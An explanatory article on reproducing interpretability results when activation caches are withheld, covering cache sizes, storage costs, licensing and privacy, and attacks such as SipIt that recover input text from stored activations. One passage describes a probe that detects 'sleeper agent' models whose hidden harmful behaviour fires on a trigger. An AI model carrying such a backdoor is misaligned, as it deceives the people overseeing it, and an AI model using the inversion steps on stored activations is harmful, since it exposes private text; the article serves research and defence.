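# Reproducing interpretability results when the raw activations are not released

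## What are activation caches and derived logs?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. An activation cache is a stored collection of these numbers, which researchers keep so that they can do later analyses without running the network again. A derived log is a file of results computed from the activations, such as a list with one score per sentence or a table of accuracies, and does not contain the activations themselves. Many interpretability papers come with a derived log but no cache. How much a reader can check in these papers depends on the steps used to compute the log from the activations.

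### One sentence inside a language model

Before a language model can process the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an integer. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each integer and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

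Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

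$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ add. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position determine the model's prediction of the next token. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.

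*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. If each of the nine words in the carrot line is one token, a forward pass produces 288 residual-stream vectors, one per token after each layer, or about 1.2 million numbers. The software normally overwrites these vectors as it goes. A researcher who wants to keep them adds a few lines of code that copy chosen vectors to memory or disk during the pass, which creates an activation cache.

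The researcher has to choose which vectors to copy. A common choice is the last token's, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input. A label like "layer 12" doesn't fully specify the vectors, because a layer has several places to copy from and the numbering can start at zero or one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, took vectors from three places in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models: inside the attention part, after the MLP, and from the residual stream once the MLP had added to it. They skip padding and the special tokens that open and close a text, and they number the layers from zero. Someone who counted from one would collect the neighbouring layer's vectors and get no error message.

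People can't interpret a saved vector just by looking at it, and its individual coordinates don't help much either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore need tools to find meaningful directions.

(An activation cache is different from a key–value cache, or KV cache. The KV cache holds intermediate results of the attention parts, which the software keeps while a model generates text so that it need not recompute them for every new token.)

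### What researchers compute from saved vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. The researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from sentences with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label. High accuracy on fresh sentences means that the property is decodable from the activations, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe.

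The difference-of-means direction takes less work. The researcher averages the vectors from each of two groups of inputs and subtracts one mean from the other to get a direction $u$. A new vector's score is its inner product with $u$. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built this way in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular year. The detector's direction came from pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but scores along the direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. The AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one. MacDiarmid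 and colleagues attribute this result to the two groups lying so far apart in activation space that many other directions would separate them too. The high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that this direction is special.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of coefficients $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

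$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small coefficients to zero, and training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x** with few nonzero coefficients. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 16,000 to a million directions, each SAE on four to sixteen billion tokens of text. People or other language models then label a direction by looking at the passages where its coefficient is high. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents", while Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any structure in activation space that tracks a human-interpretable concept and affects the model's behaviour accordingly. Below, "feature" means a direction learned by an SAE.

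The probe's weights, the direction $u$ and the SAE's matrices are all fitted objects, meaning that researchers estimate them from activations. Anyone can then apply them to new activations without having the original ones.

### From input text to published figure

A typical study passes through eight kinds of artefact, and information drops out along the way.

| Artefact | What it holds | What is gone by this point |
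|---|---|---|
| Input text | The sentences, with labels if the study needs them | Every text the researchers did not choose |
| Model weights | The trained numbers that define the network | The training run behind them, including its random seeds |
| Extraction code | Instructions for running the model and copying out vectors | Nothing yet, but the code fixes which vectors will survive |
| Raw activations (the cache) | The copied vectors | All other layers and positions, and often the link from vector to word |
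| Fitted objects | A probe, a direction or an SAE | The individual examples |
| Scores (the derived log begins here) | One or a few numbers per token or example | Every part of the vector that does not affect the score |
| Summary tables | Accuracy or AUROC for each condition | Which examples came out right and which wrong |
| Figures | Plots of the tables or scores | The exact values |

The extraction code takes two separate inputs, the text and the model's weights. The record of which word each vector came from can be lost by accident. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, shuffled their activations in batches of about a million before training. Shuffling suits an SAE, but a vector in a shuffled file can be traced to its sentence only if somebody kept an index.

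In most studies, scores lose the most information. The sleeper-agent detector reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one. Any change to the vector perpendicular to $u$ leaves the score unchanged, so infinitely many activations are consistent with each score in the file. Less is lost when the log keeps more numbers per vector. If the stream is 4,096 wide, a file with 4,096 independent scores for each token, together with their directions, contains the same information as the cache. A complete list of SAE coefficients comes close, because anyone with the decoder matrix can compute an approximate copy of each activation. Such files meet the definition of a derived log, but the name is a little misleading because the activations can be largely recovered from them.

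Derived logs can also be prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes trained pairs of language models. The first model in each pair turns an activation into a paragraph describing it, and the second turns the paragraph back into an activation. A file of those paragraphs is a derived log. The pairs themselves, which the team released for several open models, are fitted objects.

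The problem in the last row of the table has made a good deal of work for at least one team. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately train to have a known quirk, and tools for finding the quirk from activations. The team wanted results for the models in an earlier paper by Szablewski and colleagues, but that paper had published its results as figures without full numeric tables, so the team ran the interpretability pipeline itself.

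### Reproduction, replication and rebuilding

Reproduction means obtaining the published result again from the original data and code. It can start from any stage of the analysis whose files are available. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations with the noise between training runs. The paper's release includes the computed graphs, which record what is active together, and readers can recalculate the main statistics, z-scores of −17.8 and −19.9, from those arrays. The paper discloses that nobody can retrain the identical model, because it was trained before the random seed was fixed for part of its initial weights.

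Replication means testing the published claim with new data, a new implementation or another model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, plans its rhymes and that at the end of the carrot line it already represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this without needing the activations from the first study. They gave the same prompt to a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used their own tool in place of the original method. The tool's descriptions at the line break again pointed to "rabbit". When they edited a description to be about a mouse and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction, the rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts.

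Rebuilding a cache means running the same model on the same inputs again. Lieberum and colleagues considered doing this every time they trained an SAE, but decided that storing the activations on disk was cheaper than even one additional run. An outsider rebuilding their cache would need the Gemma 2 weights and the same text, which they describe as coming from the same distribution as the training text of an earlier Gemma model. New text from that distribution would produce a different cache, and an SAE trained on that cache would be a replication.

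A cache is the output of one computation and the data for the next, so rebuilding it needs its own term. Rebuilding is the first half of a full reproduction if the input text counts as the study's data, but if the cache counts as the data, rebuilding replaces it with a version that may not be identical.

Fields disagree about what "reproduction" and "replication" mean. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) cites a 2018 review by Barba that found three usages. Some disciplines make no distinction, some use "reproducibility" for reusing the original data and code, and some use "replicability" for that instead. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to articles whose results others have confirmed, adopted the third usage in 2016 and swapped the two terms in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so a badge's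 meaning depends on its date. The definitions above agree with those of the National Academies on reproduction but are looser on replication, since the Academies would call a finding that holds in a new setting, such as the rhyme result on a second model, "generalizable".

### Scores without vectors

Suppose a paper reports a probe that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on 1,000 held-out sentences. The authors release a file with each sentence, its label and the probe's score, but not the activation vectors. If each vector has 4,096 values, the reader gets 1,000 scores in place of about four million activation values.

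Those numbers and the decision threshold are enough to recompute the 94%. Such recomputation can be exact. *RAMP* (2026), a paper on scoring models that handle images and text, recalculated 16,140 model decisions from saved output scores and matched every one. Because the file also includes the sentences, readers can see which statements the probe got wrong and check whether, for example, its score rises with sentence length.

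The reader cannot run any analysis that requires fitting a new probe. This rules out the control task, which trains a second probe on the same vectors with random labels, as well as trying a simpler probe or looking at the layer below. The reader also cannot confirm from the scores alone that they came from the layer and model the paper names, because vectors from a different layer or model could have produced the same thousand numbers. Confirming this would require rebuilding the activations and applying the paper's probe to them, and this release includes neither the activations nor the probe.

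## How large are activation caches, and when is storing them worthwhile?

The size of an activation cache depends on how much text the researchers run through the model and how many numbers they keep for each token:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{vector width} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{layers} \times \text{sites per layer}$$

A site is a place inside a layer where the extraction code copies vectors, such as the output of the MLP. Each number in a vector usually takes four bytes (32-bit precision) or two (16-bit). Sites in the same layer can differ in width, in which case the total size is the sum of each site's size.

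By this formula, the vectors missing from the truth-probe release described above would take up little space. A thousand vectors of 4,096 numbers, at four bytes per number, come to 16 MB. Storing the last token's vector from every layer of a 32-layer model would still take only about half a gigabyte, so size can't explain why a study like that leaves out its activations.

It can explain the omission for sparse autoencoders, which need far more text. Lieberum and colleagues trained many of their SAEs on eight billion tokens each. The vectors in Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, are 3,584 numbers wide, and the team stored each number in four bytes. One site in one layer therefore needs

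$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 115\ \text{trillion bytes}$$

or 115 terabytes (TB). Lieberum and colleagues give the figure as about 100 tebibytes (TiB). A tebibyte is about 10% larger than a terabyte, so the two agree: 115 TB is 104 TiB.

### What the large projects stored

In 2024, the same team collected vectors from three sites in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They put the total for eight billion tokens at about 17 pebibytes (PiB), or 19,000 TB. The formula gives about 18 PiB if every site in a model has the same width. They also trained some SAEs on 16 billion tokens and others on activations from a 27-billion-parameter model, and they kept spare tokens, which brought the saved total to about 20 PiB.

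A fitted object, such as an SAE, is much smaller than the activation cache used to fit it. An SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B consists mainly of two matrices, each with 131,072 × 3,584 numbers. At four bytes per number, the matrices take up 3.8 GB, about 1/30,000 of the 115 TB of activations used for training. Gemma Scope released the weights of more than 2,000 SAEs but not the activations.

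The successor project covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes (110,000 TB) of stored data, nearly five times as much as before, but doesn't specify how much of this was activations. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives no storage figure but reports that the training method was largely unchanged. Activations probably account for nearly all of the 110 petabytes. Google DeepMind counts just over a trillion trained parameters, which at four bytes each fill only about 4 TB, so even a few hundred saved copies of every SAE would be a small part of the total. The team again published weights but not activations.

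The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a much larger model need not produce a much larger cache. The interpretability company Goodfire ran three billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and saved the vectors from one layer. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, they took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. Gemma 2 9B has about a hundredth as many parameters, but its vectors take 14 KB per token uncompressed at 32-bit precision.

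Producing the vectors was harder than storing them. Kimi K2 Thinking needs eight GPUs, and at an unoptimized speed of 100 tokens a second the job would have taken about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs models quickly for many requests at once. SGLang gains speed by joining texts from unrelated requests into one long batch and cutting long documents into chunks, so vectors from different documents come out mixed together. Goodfire's code records which document and position each vector came from, and a separate process uses these records to sort the vectors back into documents before writing them to disk.

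The engineers also extracted activations only from existing text, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. A machine with eight GPUs reached 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines can finish the job in about six hours. Goodfire used the activations to train an SAE but did not announce a release of either in the post.

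### Storing the vectors or computing them again

A team that wants to use the same vectors more than once can store them or run the model again each time. Let $R$ be the cost of one more run, $s$ the cost of storing the cache for a day, $d$ the number of days and $n$ the number of times the team uses the vectors. The first run is necessary either way, so storing is cheaper when

$$s\,d < (n-1)\,R$$

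Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth of $R$. On that estimate, a single reuse pays for the storage at least ten times over. They planned to reuse the activations many times. Their 2,000 SAEs cover roughly 200 combinations of layer and site, so each set of activations served about ten SAEs, and they also wanted to be able to retrain with different settings.

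They also name three conditions that would favour running the model again: a hard limit on disk space, slow disks, and knowing all the settings in advance, since a team could then train every SAE for a site in parallel during a single run. Disk speed matters because SAEs are small and get through their training data quickly. A single SAE for Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB of vectors per second to avoid waiting for the disk. The team built servers that read vectors once and passed them to several training jobs. Jobs that ran at different speeds did not necessarily see the same data or the same order, so the cache alone would not be enough to retrain an identical SAE.

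In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B using a limited buffer instead of saving activations in advance. The model's vectors take 8 KB per token at 16-bit precision, against two bytes for the token itself by their count, so a cache for one site and layer is 4,096 times as large as the text. (Two bytes can number only 65,536 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, so the real ratio is somewhat lower.) The language model fills the buffer, and the SAE trains on its contents in random order. Once the SAE has used half of them, the model refills the buffer and the software reshuffles it. With this method, one Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size.

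The drawback is repeated computation. He and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at each of 128 positions in the model, and each width needed its own supply of activation vectors. They estimate the redundant work at one to two times what a team with a stored cache would do. A cache would have helped them much less than a team training ten SAEs per position. They estimate that storing the vectors would have required about 2 TB of space and a disk speed of at least 500 MB per second. But 2 TB holds the vectors for only about 250 million tokens from one position, so the estimate probably assumes that a team stores part of its data at a time.

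He et al. published their SAEs and code, but this choice also means they never had a complete cache for outsiders to request.

The ratio that Lieberum and colleagues found may not hold for other teams. At 14,000 tokens a second, Goodfire's three billion tokens take one eight-GPU machine about 60 hours, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. Suppose, as round illustrative figures, that a GPU-hour costs two dollars and storing a terabyte costs 20 dollars a month. Another run would then cost about 950 dollars and storage 660 dollars a month, so storage would cost more than the run after about six weeks. At the upper end of the range from Lieberum and colleagues, where 100 days of storage cost a tenth of a run, this would take 1,000 days. They say the exact numbers depend on the model and infrastructure, but they expect storage to be cheaper in general. By either calculation, storing is cheaper for a team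 that will retrain its SAEs over the next few weeks. A public archive meant to last ten years is harder to justify on cost unless several people would otherwise have to run the model themselves.

A smaller cache would make storage more attractive. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, ICML 2026) examined whether an SAE needs new vectors throughout its training. It found that quality depends mainly on the number of distinct vectors, and that after a short early phase, training repeatedly on the same stored set works about as well as continuing to add new ones. The experiments covered Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, early, middle and late layers, and three kinds of SAE. The paper reports cutting storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality.

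If the same held for Gemma 2 9B, the 115 TB for one site and layer would shrink to between 2 and 14 TB. This is an extrapolation to a different model and training budget. The saving also applies only to SAE training, where one varied sample of text can replace another, whereas a study of particular sentences needs the vectors for those sentences.

### Caches that researchers have published

Some teams publish their activations. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) put an archive of about 3 TB on Hugging Face for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, which studies how the residual stream changes from token to token while a model writes out its reasoning. They ran eleven models on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, at least five times each. The archive links every vector to its problem, model, run, layer and token position.

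The archive is only 3 TB because the team kept five layers of each model and every tenth token. The models have between 28 and 64 layers, so keeping every layer and token would have made the archive about 56 to 128 times larger, or roughly 170 to 380 TB. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that sampling at fixed intervals may miss finer changes between the saved tokens. Readers can download parts of the archive separately, and those who only want to reproduce the paper's tables and figures don't need it, because the team supplies pre-aggregated files and the notebooks to process them.

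*EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) also released activations, as part of a dataset on human reading. The dataset contains the eye movements of 107 people reading texts written by three language models, along with the models' hidden states (the vectors between layers), their attention scores and the probabilities of the generated words. The files are manageable because the models have between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters and the texts are short enough for people to read in an experiment.

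The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, because each of a layer's several attention "heads" gives a weight to every pair of positions in the text. For a text of $T$ tokens, a layer with $H$ heads and vectors of width $d$ produces up to $HT^2$ scores, compared with $Td$ numbers in the residual stream. The scores take more space once $T$ exceeds $d/H$, which is 128 tokens for a model with 32 heads and a width of 4,096. At 10,000 tokens, they take about 78 times as much. Someone who publishes activations for long documents may have room for the residual stream vectors but not for the attention scores.

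### When a cache is too large to publish

A published cache is useful only if readers can download it. The times below assume a steady connection of one gigabit per second.

| What the team recorded | Size | Download time | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models solving problems, five layers, every tenth token | about 3 TB | 7 hours | Activations, generated text and code |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | about 33 TB, compressed | 3 days | A description of the method and results |
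| Gemma 2 9B, one site and layer | about 115 TB | 11 days | SAE weights |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three sites in every layer | about 17 PiB | 5 years | SAE weights |
| Gemma 3, all stored data | about 110 petabytes | 28 years | Weights of SAEs and related tools |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128 positions | no complete cache | none | SAE weights and code |

The only published cache in the table is about 3 TB, and the smallest unpublished one is 33 TB. The table has too few cases to establish a size cutoff for releasing caches, but download times suggest a similar range. A few terabytes can be downloaded overnight, and a well-equipped group could handle tens of terabytes. At about 100 TB and above, few readers could use a copy even if someone hosted it. Repositories also set their own limits on files and datasets, so authors with a cache of several terabytes need to check the host's terms before promising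 a release.

Beyond that size, it is easier to give readers the model weights and the text so they can compute the activations themselves. The weights of Gemma 2 9B take about 18 GB at two bytes per parameter, and eight billion tokens take 32 GB at four bytes per token. Together they would download in under seven minutes on the same connection, and the reader could then extract vectors from any layer. This works only if researchers can share the text. He and colleagues sampled their text from SlimPajama, a public collection, but they list the text behind the Gemma 2 SAEs as proprietary, so outsiders can't rebuild that cache.

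## Why are activations withheld when size is not the obstacle?

The vectors missing from the truth-probe release take up 16 MB, which any repository would host. When a team withholds a file that small, the obstacle is usually the text or the model. The text may be private, harmful or someone else's property. The model's licence may limit what users can pass on, or the developer may keep the model closed.

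### Text and models that teams cannot share freely

Hospital records are the clearest example of private text, and a researcher who runs a language model over clinical notes can't publish the notes alongside the results. Elaasar and Lopes recount in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) that Morris and colleagues built vec2text, a program that turns vectors back into text, in 2023 and tested how much personal information it could recover from clinical notes.

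A different worry is that releasing data can spread harmful text. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate on the same topic, to test whether probes can distinguish them. Publishing the full list would give people 450 harmful requests to try on other models. The study turns each request into a single score, which a team can publish without the wording.

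Third-party terms can restrict text even when it is neither private nor harmful. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) compared language models' internal representations with recordings of people's brain activity. Jia released result tables, code and scripts but not the brain recordings or the media that participants heard or watched. Readers have to get those from the original repositories or owners, on the owners' terms. The restrictions also limited the study itself, because one collection, Brain Treebank, came without rights-cleared audio or film files, so Jia could not check its brain recordings against the sound. Activations computed from a film's transcript would fall under the same terms if a reader could recover the transcript from them.

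It is unclear how much licences matter, or whether any team has withheld activations because of a licence alone. Google's terms for Gemma 2 count "works based on Gemma" as derivatives, which a cautious reader could take to include saved activations. Even so, the terms let people distribute derivatives if they attach Google's use restrictions, and Gjølbye and colleagues have published activations from eleven models.

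The developer of a closed model decides whether to release its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the rhymes of Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, but the tools they released are for open models. Even when the text is harmless, activations reveal details of a closed model, such as its width, which is the length of a residual-stream vector. Withholding activations also hurts readers most when the model is closed, because they can't regenerate them without the weights.

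### Why deleting the text is not enough

Deleting sensitive text and publishing only the vectors does not protect it if the model is open and the set of activations is complete, because people can recover the words from the vectors.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's vector after the final layer, for a prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

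$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. In a transformer built from smooth operations, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some hand-chosen weights give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into such a set.

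Rounding breaks the smoothness assumption, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 prompts, using a threshold of one millionth to count a pair as identical, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, relies on the fact that the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point:

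1. At the first position, the attacker tries a candidate token, runs the model and compares the result with the saved vector.
2. If they match, the candidate is the first token. Otherwise the attacker tries another.
3. With the first token known, the attacker repeats the test at the second position, and so on to the end.

SipIt needs at most $T \times V$ trials to recover a text of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, while trying every possible text would take $V^T$. It uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, SipIt recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

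Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery works even without an exact match, as long as the error in each saved vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Their four-bit test rounded the weights, not the saved vectors, so it doesn't show how well SipIt works on a heavily compressed cache.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a method on GPT-2 that searches for any input vector that reproduces the saved activation, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With more search steps and up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts and was at least 27 times as fast.

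A failed reconstruction from the slower method can still compromise privacy by exposing the subject of the text, because most of the method's errors were on common function words and it recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can also detect the errors without seeing the original, because a wrong token leaves a far larger mismatch with the saved vectors than a correct one.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores activations is handling the user's verbatim text and should have the same data-protection duties as if they stored the text. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned training text and did not address activations. Extending these duties to activations is the researchers' own legal argument, but it follows naturally if the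 text is personal data.

### What the attacker must hold

SipIt needs the model's weights and tokeniser, the layer the vectors came from, and a vector for every position in order. Keeping the layer secret gives little protection, because a 32-layer model with three sites per layer has only 96 possible sites to check.

Leaving out positions helps more. Gjølbye and colleagues kept activations for only every tenth token, so an attacker using SipIt's test would have to guess ten tokens at once, with about $10^{51}$ possible combinations for a vocabulary of 128,000. An attacker who used gradients or knowledge of ordinary English could probably narrow the search, but SipIt's guarantee of a short search no longer applies.

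Shuffling activations is a less reliable way to protect the text behind them. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an earlier attack that tests candidate tokens against a known prefix to recover the text from hidden states, even after a defender has permuted their rows or coordinates. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled vectors from many documents together for SAE training, which makes the search larger.

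Many studies keep only one vector per text. The longest line of research on recovering text from such a vector concerns embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single pooled vector for uses such as search. Vec2text first guesses the text from its vector. A second network then embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess, repeating these steps several times. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys such methods and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors.

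Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings in their strongest setting. Elaasar and Lopes adapted the method to newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring capitalisation. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 14.8% and 11.1% for GTR-base, an older open model. The texts and settings differ between the two studies, so the lower rates in the newer one don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers.

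A last-token activation from a language model seems harder to decode. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a decoder on 500,000 pairs of GPT-2 vectors and texts. It recovered no text exactly from a single vector and got 7.8% of tokens right. A similar decoder recovered 94% of texts exactly when given the vectors from all 32 positions. Nikolaou and colleagues assume that SipIt has a vector for every position and leave the single-vector case to future work, although Bell describes SipIt as working from a single vector. Their theorem guarantees that the last vector identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find that prompt.

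If one decoder fails to recover text from activations, that is weak evidence that they are safe to release. An attacker with a list of possible texts can run each through the model and look for the matching vector, without using a decoder. An attacker may also need only the gist. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that tries to recover the meaning of a prompt from a single hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

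### Adding noise

A team might add random noise to each vector before publishing it. Bell tested this for a single last-token vector from one layer. The attacker tried to pick the text that produced the vector from 50,000 candidates. To measure how much the noise damaged the vector, Bell put the noisy version back into the model and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same.

Bell tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise. None preserved at least half of the predictions while keeping the attacker's success rate to half or less, and none qualified when the requirement was lowered to 20% of predictions. At 10%, three combinations qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

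Noise can look effective against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. In a smaller test on Mistral-7B with 500 candidates, Bell concentrated the noise in directions that separate prompts but have relatively little effect on predictions. An attacker who chose the nearest candidate by ordinary distance was right 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that damaged predictions equally. But an attacker who knows the noise covariance $\Sigma$ can use a different distance:

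$$d^2 = (\tilde h - h_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde h - h_c)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the noisy vector and $h_c$ is a candidate's clean vector. This measure gives little weight to the noisiest directions, and the attacker found the right text every time by using it.

Only one kind of noise, which is largest in the coordinates that affect predictions least, kept every attacker's success to 0.1% or less at all 32 combinations of model and layer. With this noise, the decoder that reads all 32 positions went from recovering 94% of texts exactly to recovering none. Noise spread equally over all coordinates left 22.6% of texts exactly recoverable and 95.3% of individual tokens correct. But the stronger protection greatly alters predictions, since every setting in Bell's sweep that held the attacker's success to 50% or less preserved under 20% of them.

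Bell also proves a general limit. Suppose the noise may change the model's predictions by at most $K$, measured as the expected KL divergence to first approximation. For vectors $d$ numbers wide, there is always some direction in which the squared signal-to-noise ratio is at least

$$\frac{\rho^2 d}{2K}$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the difference between two vectors, measured by its effect on predictions. Wider models are therefore harder to protect in the worst case. Bell notes that the worst direction need not separate any two real prompts, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the failed settings.

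Next-token prediction may be too strict a test of whether noisy activations are useful for interpretability. Refitting a difference-of-means direction involves averaging many vectors, and averaging 1,000 of them shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 32. Noise that makes each vector useless for prediction could therefore leave the direction nearly intact. Bell didn't test probes, so these results don't show whether a noisy cache would be useful for checking them.

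The evidence for pooled vectors is also mixed. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings with a small amount of Gaussian noise, which disrupts vec2text because both the target and the embedding of each guess are noisy. They trained a network, using only noisy examples, to remove the noise before inversion. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original, rose by about 154% over vec2text on the same noisy vectors. This gain is relative to a low starting point, so it does not mean that the attack recovers most texts. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an existing inversion method failed to recover meaningful wording when the defender combined every four tokens into one vector and added noise. Measuring the strength of that defence would require an attack designed for it.

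### How much a derived log gives away

The same questions apply to files that contain no raw activations. The table ranks common kinds of release by how much text an outsider could recover from them, and includes a complete cache for comparison.

| What the team releases | What an outsider needs | What the outsider can recover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids | The public tokeniser | The text | Direct lookup, no attack needed |
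| Activations at every position | Weights, layer and order | The text | 100% of 20-token prompts on GPT-2 Small (Nikolaou and colleagues) |
| One pooled embedding | Queries to the embedding model | Many short texts, and the gist of others | 11% to 47% of short instructions exactly (Elaasar and Lopes) |
| One last-token activation | Weights and a list of candidates | The right candidate, if it is on the list | No exact recovery by a trained decoder (Bell) |
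| One or a few projections per token | Weights and the directions | Unknown, possibly much of the text | None of these studies tested it |
| One score per text | Weights, the probe and a candidate | Support for a guess | None of these studies tested it |

Token ids come first because anyone with the tokenizer can convert them back into text. Removing the sentences from a file but leaving the ids still exposes the text.

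The inversion rates above for pooled embeddings may not apply to pooled activations. Developers train embedding models to preserve a text's meaning in one vector, whereas interpretability researchers often pool vectors from a model without that training. Schwarz, for example, takes the largest value of each coordinate across a request's tokens.

The risk of releasing projections is the hardest to judge. A projection is an activation's score along a direction, and a file might hold one for each token to show where in a text a feature is active. An attacker who has the weights and the direction could run SipIt's test on these scores instead of full vectors. A score recorded to three digits can take about 1,000 values, so at best it would narrow a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens to about 128 candidates. Later scores depend on earlier tokens, so they would rule out some wrong guesses, and the attacker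 could use a language model to discard implausible ones. A long file of precise projections might therefore reveal more than a single last-token vector. Rounding the scores would make the attack harder.

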